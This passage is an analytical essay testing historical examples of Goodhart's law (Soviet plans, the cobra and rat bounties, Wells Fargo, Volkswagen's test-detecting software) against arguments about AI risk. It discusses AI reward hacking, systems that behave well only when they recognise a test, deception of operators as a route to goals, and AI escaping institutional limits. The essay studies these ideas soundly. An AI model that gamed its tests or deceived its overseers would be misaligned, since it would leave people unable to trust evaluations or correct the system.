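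The Ryazan affair is the best-known exception to this caution. In December 1958, Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, promised enormous increases and at first seemed to achieve them. His province slaughtered huge numbers of livestock, including horses, and officials counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. Larionov shot himself, and the scandal became public in January 1961.

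Ryazan is poor evidence that stronger optimisers do more damage, because the officials were no cleverer than before and only the target had become much harder to meet. Harrison also concludes that if Larionov had lied less and slaughtered more, he would have met the plan more honestly but left consumers worse off in the long run. On this view, the fraud spared the country some of the harm that faithfully pursuing a bad target would have done. Writers who treat gaming as the danger in these stories tend to miss this possibility.

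### How common it was

The records don't show what share of Soviet targets managers gamed. The party files contain fewer than five cases of plan fraud a year, far too few if the interviewees were right that nearly everyone did it. Harrison thinks these cases are a small fraction of the total, and gives a rough calculation. It starts from a review of surveys of scientists, in which 34% admitted to lesser malpractice, such as dropping awkward data points, and 2% to fabricating data, a ratio of seventeen to one. If minor plan frauds outnumbered major ones by the same ratio, one major fraud in three came to light, and minor frauds made up a twentieth of the reported cases, then only about one minor fraud in a thousand came to light.

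The same assumptions, applied to the 88 party cases, imply only about 4,300 minor frauds in twenty years. That would make fraud rare, since there were tens of thousands of enterprises and many reported every month. The figure is probably this low because far fewer than one major fraud in three reached the files in Moscow, as local party committees dealt with most cases themselves. Nobody knows that share, and the estimate of total fraud can change by a factor of a hundred or more depending on it.

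Even an exact count of false reports would leave out the kind of gaming in the nail story. A manager who made thick steel to meet a plan set in tons, and reported the tonnage truthfully, committed no plan fraud and would not appear in Harrison's data.

### The dispute of 2010

Readers of the 2010 LessWrong essay argued about whether the Soviet stories were typical. The essay had said that people laugh at the nail factory because their own societies are much better run than Soviet Russia. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the Soviet Union was about average by broad measures. Its people had electricity and clean water, and it did reasonably well on life expectancy and child mortality. The commenter thought it also did acceptably on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of a country's output, which is hard to game.

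Others replied that Soviet output figures were untrustworthy because they counted worthless goods such as giant nails. One put military spending at about half of Soviet GDP. Another objected that a state that had killed tens of millions of its people through camps, starvation and purges could hardly count as average.

A commenter who partly sided with the first one wrote that the stories about tiny nails "are true, but they are not representative", and that laughing at them reinforces false beliefs about Soviet efficiency. This commenter added that the CIA tried to exclude worthless goods from its own estimates of Soviet GDP. An opponent doubted that it could do so effectively, because an economy that makes twice as many shirts and half as many shoes as people want wastes a lot of cloth, even though the shirts are not worthless. When somebody asked for a source for the nails, the commenter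 admitted that the giant nail was a joke and that the tiny ones came from anecdotes heard in conversation, and offered the passages from Nove instead.

"True but not representative" is a reasonable description of the sheet steel and the Saratov gear-cutters, though not of the nails. But "not representative" was a guess, because nobody in the exchange had counted cases. The first commenter's figures don't settle the matter either, since a country can waste a great deal of steel on thick sheet and still bring electricity to its villages. The figures do make it hard to believe that every Soviet target became useless, as the popular wording of Goodhart's law would imply.

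Another reader asked whether the measures that people use to judge the Soviet Union are the same ones that its officials were trying to raise. By this test, life expectancy is better evidence than GDP, because no factory had a quota for it. Nove partly defended the output figures, arguing that managers probably cheated about as much in one year as in another, so reported output might be too high but its growth would be about right. Harrison's party cases count against this, because they came in waves that peaked during the war, in 1952 and above all in 1960.

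Figures on the quality of ordinary goods are closer to a fair sample than any list of anecdotes. In *Hard Times for Ivan*, Time magazine reported that only 0.6% of Soviet footwear earned the official seal of quality in 1974. A new state inspection system caused an upheaval in industry when it began in January 1987, and factories were still recovering that summer, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987). This evidence suggests that poor goods were common, but it does not show why. A shoe can fall apart because of bad leather or an old machine, whatever the factory's target.

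## Bounties on cobras and rats

A bounty pays for one thing at a time, so it should be easier to tell whether the payment caused the gaming than it is with a bad shoe, which can have many causes. The best-known story about a bounty is set in Delhi under British rule. The authorities are worried about cobras and offer money for every dead one, so people start to breed them for the reward. When the authorities find out, they cancel the reward, and the breeders release their worthless snakes, which leaves Delhi with more cobras than before.

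The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous in 2001 with *Der Kobra-Effekt*, a book about mistakes in economic policy. "Cobra effect" became a common name for an incentive that worsens the problem it is meant to solve, and Manheim and Garrabrant adopted it in their taxonomy. In 2012 the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told the story as fact on the American podcast Freakonomics. He attributed the bounty to "the British governor, or whoever" and said that the released snakes had made the problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude". There is little evidence for any part of the story, as Le Breton notes in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024).

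### What officials in India wrote

The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story through newspapers and government files of the time and concludes that the events almost certainly never happened. It gives dates and file numbers so other people can check its quotations. The Society rescues snakes in India and campaigns for people to live alongside them.

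British officials had good reason to pay for dead snakes. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite, estimated in 1878 that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India, and doctors had no antidote. John Shortt, a doctor, had offered 500 rupees for an effective remedy, and the Maharajah of Travancore added 1,000, but nobody won the prize. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province covering much of southern India, began to pay two annas, or threepence, for each venomous snake.

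In March 1872 people across the whole Presidency killed 74 snakes for the reward. In March 1873 they killed 425,057. Over the year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes, about a third of it in March 1873. News of a reward takes time to spread, and some districts had hardly taken part, so the steep rise doesn't have to mean that people were breeding snakes. Snakes were also plentiful. The official who supervised rewards around Bangalore, in neighbouring Mysore, thought there were about 1,000 cobras per square mile there. Even at a tenth of that density, an area less than a tenth the size of the Presidency would have held 1.25 million.

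On 28 May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. The *Morning Advertiser*, a London newspaper, reported that September that the government seemed to have regretted its generosity. It added that "it was alleged that some of the natives used to breed cobras" for the reward. But it said in the same sentence that so much land was covered in scrub that people could catch a seemingly unlimited number of snakes, which is a reason to doubt the allegation.

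The Friends of Snakes Society says the government was clearly worried about money, not fraud. It is probably right, although it quotes a journalist's guess about the motive rather than the order itself. The order is better evidence because it ended payments for every venomous snake except cobras, and a government that believed people were breeding cobras would hardly have kept paying for them.

By 1876 the rumour had spread to Bengal and grown. The *Driffield Times*, a Yorkshire newspaper, repeated an insinuation that Indians had used their back yards to rear nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal. It put the total for 1875 at 82,391, which would mean they had reared about 74,000. An earlier trial bounty in Bengal had brought in only a few dozen cobras, but it ran outside the snake season and paid only about a day's wage per cobra, and people in one district had to carry the cobras alive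 for several hours to claim it. Breeding therefore isn't needed to explain the jump to 82,391.

The government of Bombay took the idea of breeding more seriously. In a resolution of April 1877, it considered whether higher rewards would reduce deaths from snakebite and decided there could be "little doubt" that they would simply "put a premium on breeding" snakes. This was a prediction, and the officials named no breeder and cited no investigation. The omission is more significant than an ordinary gap in the archives, because they were arguing against higher rewards and a real cobra farm would have been their best evidence.

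Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson, its honorary secretary, replied in June 1887 that this was "highly improbable". To the best of his knowledge, cobras had "never been known to breed in confinement", and the local vipers were unlikely to do so outside a carefully built enclosure. Phipson was giving an opinion by letter and does not seem to have looked for farms, though the Friends of Snakes Society calls this an expert investigation. People have since bred cobras in captivity, but villagers in the 1880s may not have known how.

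Phipson also suggested how the rumour had started. People in the forests often collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, then claimed the reward if the young were venomous. Some people may also have kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers for a short time and claimed for the young. An official who saw a pot of hatching snakes could easily have mistaken its owner for a breeder. But the collectors had not bred these snakes, and the government was getting the dead snakes it paid for. Phipson thought the government should encourage the egg collectors. The count may still have overstated the benefit a little, since many hatchlings would have died anyway before they could bite anyone.

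Fayrer rejected the breeding theory too. In a note of November 1891, which the government of India circulated to the provinces, he wrote that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes" because they take so long to grow. Phipson's letter weakens this argument, because if people could claim the reward for newly hatched snakes, they had no need to raise them. Fayrer also supported bounties, which gave him a motive to dismiss an objection to them. The Friends of Snakes Society considers him an especially useful witness because of that support, but it seems to make his testimony weaker.

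The Society has a stake in the question, since it wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", which it regards as part of a racist fable. It found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, but that doesn't prove that nobody in British India ever bred snakes for money. Somebody may well have tried in the provinces where the reward was as high as two rupees, sixteen times what Madras first paid.

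However, the popular story claims much more than that. The allegations that the Friends of Snakes Society found are about Madras, Bengal and Bombay, not Delhi. None of the people it quotes, including the journalists who passed on the rumour, says that breeders released their snakes or that the number of snakes rose. Madras also did not cancel its bounty on cobras in 1873. The story's ending therefore has the least support, although the story is only an example of the cobra effect if the ending is true.

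Fayrer's 1878 paper does document some gaming by officials, who had falsified records or paid inflated claims in earlier bounty schemes for wild animals. The Society mentions this only to say, fairly, that it is no evidence against local people. But these officials are a better example of a gamed bounty in British India than the cobra story.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

The historian Michael Vann came across the Hanoi story in 1995 while working through colonial archives in France. He was bored, and asked for a file called "Destruction of Animals in the City" because of its morbid title. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini that has the same title as Vann's book on the subject, he says the file contained about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed each day in two districts of Hanoi from April to July 1902.

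The counts start at a few hundred a day and soon reach thousands. Vann read some out on Freakonomics, including 7,442 for 19 May and 20,114 for 12 June. The counts later fall to a few dozen, and the last form records no rats. Nothing in the file explains the figures, so Vann spent years reconstructing the story from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

Rats bred in the modern sewers the French had built under their part of Hanoi and climbed up the pipes into French homes, sometimes through the toilets. Scientists had recently discovered that rat fleas spread bubonic plague, so the authorities hired Vietnamese workers to kill the rats. They also offered the public a bounty of one cent per rat. As Vann explains in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked people to bring only the tails.

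After about three months, the authorities noticed live rats without tails just outside the city. People had cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed. The authorities then found rat farms in suburban villages and a network that smuggled rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

The daily counts come from the original forms, but the evidence for the farms comes from French officials' reports. On Freakonomics, Vann credits the discovery to one health official, who found a farm while looking around a village on the edge of Hanoi. This is much better evidence than the Bombay resolution, because the official reported a farm he had found rather than one he expected. It is still a colonial official's account of how local people cheated. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, based on another interview with Vann, notes that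 Vietnamese accounts from the time are harder to find. Anyone who distrusts the cobra rumour because it fitted colonial prejudices should be a little cautious here too.

The high daily counts may also be unrelated to the farms. According to Saigoneer, hired rat-catchers killed the 20,114 rats of 12 June, and the authorities extended the bounty to everyone only afterwards. Freakonomics and *Cobra skin and rat tails*, a column in The Week by the Indian economist Bibek Debroy, give the same order of events. But in the conversation with Franceschini, the public bounty starts in April, and Vann connects the hundreds of thousands of reported kills with the tails. If the first version is right, the best-documented numbers in the story are counts of rats the workers killed in the sewers and are not evidence of gaming.

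The claim that Hanoi ended up with more rats than before has weaker support. Debroy states it as a fact, and Vann has said that the French were furious because their money was increasing the number of rats. But the forms record only dead rats, and nobody seems to have counted the living ones. The number of rats could also have risen without any farms, since the new sewers had no predators and, by Debroy's figures, a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year.

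The rat bounty is a better illustration than the cobra bounty for arguments about AI, because it is easy to see where the proxy went wrong. The officials wanted to prevent plague, so they targeted the rats that carried it, and they paid for tails because tails were easier to handle than bodies. Paying for tails let people earn the reward without killing anything. AI developers make a similar compromise when they replace slow human judgement with a quick automatic test.

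The rat bounty is also a better existence proof than the cobra bounty. OpenAI's researchers used it to argue that intelligence doesn't prevent reward hacking, and one real rat farm is enough to show that, whether or not the number of rats rose. Proving that an incentive can make a problem worse requires a case in which somebody measured the problem itself.

Vann picked the file because it looked strange, so we can't use the Hanoi case to estimate how often bounties fail. But he did not pick it to fit a theory. He told Franceschini that the idea of a perverse incentive was completely new to him when the producers of Freakonomics phoned him in 2012.

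### Pig tails in Georgia

The producers also found a more recent bounty, for which someone had estimated the number of living animals. In 2007 Fort Benning, an American army base in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig they killed. Rob Holtfreter, a doctoral student in wildlife sciences, estimated that the base had about 1,000 pigs at the start. After a year and a half, hunters had reported killing more than that, but Holtfreter's tracking and trapping data showed that the population was growing.

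Some of the reports were hard to believe. Holtfreter doubted that anybody had killed 30 pigs on a sandy hilltop where the army drove tanks. A local butcher told Freakonomics that people had asked him for spare tails. But one of the base's biologists said he had no record of cheating, and few people thought it was widespread.

The pigs probably multiplied for other reasons. A drought was ending, so there was more food in the woods, and the base gave hunters cafeteria leftovers to use as bait. A hunter might shoot three or four pigs from the road while fifteen others went on eating. The bounty ended after three years, having cost about $125,000. Its effects were measured better than those of Hanoi's bounty, which also backfired, but bait seems to have done more damage than fake tails. This makes the pig bounty an awkward example of Goodhart's law, since the pigs could have multiplied even if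 every hunter had been honest.

### Why writers still tell the cobra story

Siebert's omission of the rats is understandable, because Vann first published his research on them in 2003. Later writers have less excuse. On Freakonomics, Vann proposed the name "rat effect" just after Mehrotra had told the cobra story, but the presenter kept using "cobra effect". Saigoneer repeats the cobra story as fact in an article about the rats. The blog Farnam Street admits that the story "may be apocryphal" but considers it instructive enough to repeat. Debroy is more careful in The Week, where he writes that he has seen nothing to suggest that the cobra incident happened and then tells the rat story as the true one.

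Farnam Street's approach is fine for an illustration, since its readers know what kind of story they are reading. A writer who presents the cobra story as history has made a small mistake, but a quick search would have raised doubts about the story, so the writer's other examples are worth checking. The mistake suggests that the writer took the story, and perhaps the other examples, from other people who write about incentives. It is much weaker evidence against the writer's conclusion about AI, which may not depend on the story.

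The more serious problem is circular reasoning. The cobra story is easy to believe without a source because it is what people who know about incentives would expect. The Bombay officials expected the same thing in 1877, and so had "little doubt" about it, though they cited no case. Someone who believes the story because Goodhart's law predicts it can't use it as evidence for Goodhart's law. The rat farms are better evidence because, by Vann's account, an official went to a village and found one.

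## Corporate fraud and the comparison of AI with companies

The Hanoi story depends on what one official reported finding in a village. The evidence for two recent corporate frauds is much stronger, because American investigators could demand emails, question employees and threaten prosecution. Volkswagen, the German carmaker, pleaded guilty in 2017 to a conspiracy to cheat on emissions tests. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted in 2020 that its staff had opened millions of accounts or other products without permission or by fraud. Each company signed a detailed statement of facts and promised not to contradict it in public.

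Lawyers negotiated these statements, and a company may accept a doubtful claim to avoid a trial. In both documents, much of the blame also falls on a few managers identified only by letters. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own fraud, so the main facts are about as secure as facts about a gamed institution can be, while the stories about the nails and the cobras have no comparable admission to support them.

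### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. From at least 2000 it published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household, and presented its growth to investors as proof that the strategy worked. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank, executives also told investors that the bank sold customers only what they needed. The professed goal was therefore to have customers who needed and used the bank's products, and the proxy was how many products they had.

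Leaders of Wells Fargo's retail bank raised the sales targets nearly every year until 2013. The bank's independent directors found in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that people at the bank called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012 a branch banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Bankers who fell short risked bad reviews, and many thought they would lose their jobs. Those who cheated blamed this pressure more often than they mentioned the bonuses.

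Employees called the cheating "gaming". To get credit for some new accounts, they had to show that the customer had deposited money, presumably because a customer who does so is more likely to want the account. So some employees opened an account in a customer's name and briefly moved the customer's own money into it. An online-banking sale required a debit card with a working PIN, so they made up PINs. Some also changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would not reach them.

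Managers could game the quality checks without faking anything. The bank tracked the share of new accounts that customers funded. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above the 87.5% minimum, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%, since a branch that insisted on funding would open fewer accounts. She treated the measure of quality as another quota to meet by a small margin, much as Soviet managers claimed only slightly more output than the plan required.

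Nobody knows exactly how many accounts were fake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) gives 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that "may not have been authorized", from May 2011 to July 2015. Consultants had searched Wells Fargo's records for suspicious patterns, such as an account that received the minimum deposit from another account and then showed no activity. Some customers open an account and forget about it, so the count probably includes genuine accounts. Wells Fargo later extended the search to cover January 2009 to September 2016 and found about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts. The claim that the bank opened 3.5 million fake accounts is therefore slightly too strong for those years, although the gaming began by 2002 and nobody has counted the earlier cases.

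About 190,000 of the 3.5 million accounts incurred fees, and the bank refunded roughly $6 million. In 2016 it agreed to pay penalties of $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle the criminal investigation and two related civil cases. The bank dismissed more than 5,300 employees between 2011 and 2016, nearly all of them from branches.

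The cross-sell metric was still a rough guide to how many products households had and used. When executives worked on a stricter version in 2015, they found that as many as a tenth of the products counted by the existing metric had gone unused for a year. But when the metric rose by 0.11 products per household during 2013, none of that growth reflected more use of the products the bank already counted. Of the rise, 0.04 came from adding a type of product that the bank had not counted before, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year. Investors were watching the metric's growth and managers were under pressure to deliver it, and the bank told investors that it had achieved record cross-selling.

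Unlike the older stories, the directors' report also compares periods of higher and lower pressure in the same institution. Each January the bank raised its daily sales targets in a campaign called Jump into January. From 2008 onwards, customers funded a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. Some bankers held back December's new accounts to count them in January, the reverse of the Soviet trick of counting next month's output early. Over the longer run, the funded share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as targets became harder to meet. It recovered to more than 95% by 2016.

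This is good evidence for premise 2 of the argument about AI, that pressure separates a proxy from the true goal. It is not evidence for premise 3, that more capable optimisers separate them further, because the bankers were no more capable in January than in December. It is harder to tell what contributed most to the recovery, because the bank eased its targets in 2013 but also started to police sales more closely, and the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the cheating late that year. Still, much of the recovery came before the bank announced in September 2016 that it would end product sales targets, which suggests that the effects of a bad target can stop getting worse before anyone abolishes it.

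But as with Khrushchev's armchairs, many people knew about the problem for years before anyone fixed it. In 2002 the bank dismissed a group of employees in Colorado for gaming. In 2004 an internal investigator wrote of a "growing plague", and in 2005 another described the problem as "spiraling out of control". Senior leaders of the retail bank treated bad sales as a normal part of doing business and told the board that a few dishonest employees were to blame.

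In arguments about AI, the Wells Fargo case shows that people can meet a target by faking the result, and can also fake the checks meant to catch them. Baker and colleagues caught a coding agent doing something similar to get past its tests.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's cheating was different because its cars did meet the emissions limits in regulators' standard tests. In 2006 the company was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, were about to take full effect. Supervisors concluded that they could not build an engine that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. The plea agreement between Volkswagen and the US Department of Justice describes what they did instead.

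Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place, and published the sequence of speeds the car would follow. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence. The software ran the emissions controls as the law required during a test but cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

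Some engineers objected to the function, which Volkswagen had borrowed from its subsidiary Audi. In May 2006, one warned colleagues that it existed purely to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" for the American project. That November, employees explained the software to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead with it and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was misclassifying ordinary driving as a test and keeping the cars in the cleaner mode for too long, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at detecting tests. Cars would now start in road mode and switch to the cleaner mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen later installed this change in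 cars it had already sold, and its employees told customers that the update was an improvement.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 585,000 cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests in the United States from 2009 to 2015. The US Department of Justice announced a settlement of $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The cheating came to light because researchers tested the cars in a way that the software did not recognise. A team at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The two Volkswagens among them emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory test limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year, they answered increasingly specific questions from California's air regulator with false explanations and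 supposed fixes. Then regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road.

An honest auditor could have found a fake account at Wells Fargo by phoning the customer, but an honest inspector who repeated Volkswagen's laboratory test would have got the same good result every time. The Volkswagen case therefore supports a more worrying claim about AI, that a system may behave well because it recognises a test and behave differently afterwards, which repeating the same test would not reveal, however carefully it was done.

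Volkswagen's engineers designed the car's test mode on purpose. An AI developer who wants a safe system would not do this, so training would have to produce such a mode by accident. The Volkswagen case shows that people can deliberately make test results misleading, but we need other evidence that training can have the same effect. The case applies more directly to AI companies, which might build or adjust a model to pass a regulator's safety tests. This second comparison assumes only that some AI companies resemble some carmakers.

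### Lance Armstrong and the advantage of deceiving

The best-known comparison of this kind in writing about AI is the "Lance Armstrong problem", which Holden Karnofsky described in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI safety seems hard to measure*. Armstrong appeared to be clean as he won race after race during professional cycling's crackdown on drugs, but he was taking drugs and hiding it well. Karnofsky argued that it is hard to tell whether an intelligent agent is "behaving well" or only "appearing to behave well", so a successful safety test may show only that the AI is good at hiding what it does.

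Armstrong's case differs slightly from Volkswagen's because he took the drugs and concealed the traces, whereas Volkswagen's cars actually became cleaner during the test. An AI system might likewise do something forbidden and cover it up, or it might follow the rules only while it detects a test. Better inspection of the results could expose the cover-up, but catching the second kind of system requires a test it does not recognise.

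Karnofsky wished that AI safety research could work by testing a system and trusting a good result, as he said car safety research mostly does. The Volkswagen scandal makes car testing look less reliable than this contrast implies, although it involved emissions tests rather than crash tests. Cars are simple compared with advanced AI, and the regulators had engineers, laboratories and legal powers, yet the company deceived them for years. Tests in such fields seem trustworthy mainly when nobody has both a strong motive and the means to design for the test.

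*Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's post, attributes the difficulty to the world rather than to the AI, because deceiving its operators may really be the best way for a system to achieve some of its objectives. Developers can try to make this untrue, stop the system from noticing it, or stop it from acting on it. The reply argues that the first option is as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI the right goals.

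Volkswagen fits this description well. Its clean mode had drawbacks that the cheating software avoided. In Audi's larger engines, for example, the software used less of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, so the cars needed a smaller tank and had more boot space. Cheating therefore helped to sell cars, and no regulator could have kept the company's engineers from noticing this. Managers acted on it despite the objections raised inside the company in 2006. Regulators could still make cheating less attractive by testing cars on the road and imposing large fines. Such penalties might not deter an AI system, because unlike a company it may not want money or anything else a regulator can take away.

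### How common corporate fraud is

The Wells Fargo and Volkswagen frauds became famous because they were enormous, so they do not show how often companies cheat. Counting known frauds does not show this either, because successful frauds stay hidden. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a way to account for hidden frauds in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023).

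Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a giant accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed in 2002 after Enron's fraud became public. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely, as did regulators and journalists. The researchers compared how often frauds that had started before the collapse came to light at these companies and at similar companies that Andersen had not audited.

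Suppose that both groups had the same rate of fraud to begin with, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. If investigators caught three times as many frauds there as elsewhere, ordinary scrutiny must find only a third of them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales arrived at about this figure, the same fraction that Harrison assumed for major Soviet plan frauds. They estimate that in an average year 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud (broadly, deceiving investors), with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

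Some frauds presumably escaped even the extra scrutiny, which would make the true rate higher than the estimate. But if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients, its former clients would have had more fraud to find, and the estimate would be too high. Dyck, Morse and Zingales argue that Andersen's clients were much like other companies, and their estimate depends heavily on that similarity.

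This estimate is close to what Barnett asked for when he criticised analogies, which was a count that includes the companies nobody tells stories about. It suggests that serious corporate fraud is common enough for regulators to plan for. It also suggests that about nine in ten large companies do not commit securities fraud in a given year, though nearly all of them set targets for their staff. But the estimate covers only fraud, not gaming in general. It would not include a salesperson who talks a customer into a second account they didn't want, because no investor is deceived. Applying a rate for American companies to AI systems would also require an argument that the two belong in the same class.

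### The company as a model of misaligned AI

Some writers compare AI with companies in general, honest ones included. Ajeya Cotra has said that corporations are made up of people but often pursue something other than a simple average of what those people want. If so, the world already contains powerful agents whose goals differ from those of their members.

Wells Fargo fits Cotra's remark fairly well. Branch staff wanted to keep their jobs, senior managers wanted growth, and the chief executive believed that nearly all employees behaved properly. Probably few of them wanted fake accounts for their own sake, but the sales targets led to millions of suspicious accounts. Volkswagen is a worse fit, because particular supervisors knew what the software did and chose to use it, which we can explain without crediting the company with a goal of its own.

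In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, used corporations to argue against the standard case for AI risk. In her summary of that case, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, the results they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control of the future. Grace then replaced "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals, their goals are not quite those of humanity, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual. The argument seems to work nearly as well for corporations, yet few people expect them to end human civilisation. Corporations do cause harm, but other people and institutions mostly limit it.

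Grace considered an existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could be confident that disaster was overwhelmingly likely. She expected people to answer that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to take over. She replied that the original argument would then have to include these conditions, and somebody would have to show that AI meets them.

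Readers gave more or less the answers she expected. One pointed out that employees often work against each other, more so as a company grows, and that they can stop the company from going too far. The same reader added that large conspiracies tend to leak. Another argued that AI systems could think much faster than people, copy themselves and share knowledge directly, so a group of them could coordinate far better than any company.

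The two frauds only partly support the claim that people restrain companies. At Volkswagen, engineers rightly objected in 2006, but the company went on selling the cars for years, and the employee who spoke to the regulators did so only after an outside study had prompted questions. At Wells Fargo, thousands of people took part in the gaming while others complained. People inside a company evidently restrain moderate wrongdoing only slowly. They may restrain extreme wrongdoing much better, since an employee who would open a fake account to keep a job would probably not help to kill anyone, but neither case tests this.

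The claim that companies have limited capability looks stronger. In 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its management. The bank could not get around or ignore the order, and it spent years meeting the conditions. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). An AI system that could evade such an order would be far more dangerous than a bank, even if its goals were no worse.

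Grace's objection therefore works against any argument that infers catastrophe from a bad goal alone, since companies with bad goals are a counterexample, but not against one that also shows why AI would escape the limits that hold companies back. Employees are one of those limits, and it could disappear even without a large increase in AI capability. In a company run by AI systems, as some disaster scenarios describe, there might be no engineer to object to the software and no employee to tell the regulator about it.

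## The four mechanisms in the Goodhart taxonomy

When a bank employee opens a fake account or a scout recruits a tall but clumsy basketball player, the proxy overstates the true goal. The reasons differ, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. MIRI's *New paper*, a short summary from 2018, illustrates all four with basketball.

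Anyone who selects on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, which Garrabrant calls *regressional* Goodhart. For example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, and height itself helps. But the best player when Garrabrant was writing was only 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good. Selecting players by height therefore also selects for people who are tall and otherwise ordinary.

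Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8'11" (2.72 m). He had a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball at all. This is an example of *extremal* Goodhart, because the link between height and skill comes from people of fairly normal height and doesn't hold at the extreme.

In *causal* Goodhart, somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and starts practising basketball. One of Garrabrant's readers suggested the example of a coach who puts the team in high-heeled shoes, which slow the players down and injure their feet. A coach who picks players who are already tall avoids this problem, which arises only when someone changes the proxy instead of using it to choose.

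*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party. Basketball scouts prefer tall players, so young players lie about their height. A professional named Collins recalled telling his university's press officer that he wanted to be seven feet tall, and he was listed at that height from then on. In the general model, an agent with its own goal, W, knows that somebody else is selecting on the proxy. The agent makes high proxy values coincide with high values of W, so they no longer coincide with the true goal.

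### When the highest score is still the best choice

The regressional case is the mildest of the four, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance, which is a measure of spread. The expected value of G for a given score is then

G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

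which here is half the score. A score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, so anyone who takes the score at face value will on average be disappointed by 2. A score of 6 predicts 3, so the disappointment grows to 3. But 3 is still better than 2, and the best policy is still to choose the highest score. If the noise had three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 would predict only 1, and the policy would be the same.

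*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a proxy like this as "inefficient" but "not doomed", although the result can change if very large errors are common enough. Someone who knows the two variances can avoid the disappointment by halving every score. If the variances are unknown, they can choose with one proxy and judge the choice with another whose errors are independent, as machine-learning developers do when they hold back some of their data for testing.

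In the extremal case, the goal can fall as the proxy reaches extreme values. Garrabrant's abstract example is a goal and a proxy that are correlated, but with a limit on which combinations are possible. For instance, suppose the proxy M and the goal G each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and that M² + G² can never exceed 25. The predicted goal value is about 2.4 at a proxy score of 3 and about 2.6 at a score of 4, but it drops to about 2.0 at a score of 4.5. At 5, the highest possible score, G must be 0.

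Fewer than one case in 30,000 scores as high as 4, so someone who studied a thousand ordinary cases would see a strong correlation and no sign of the limit. The sensible policy here is to choose a good score but not an extreme one. In the noise example, that policy would reduce value with no benefit.

Garrabrant's example of extremal Goodhart is sugar. A taste for it served people well when sweet food was scarce, but harms them now that they can have as much as they like. One reader objected that sugar had always been an accurate guide to calories, and that only the benefit of eating more calories had changed. Garrabrant replied that this was the point, since the proxy worked only in the range where the taste evolved.

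### Losing the correlation and losing the value

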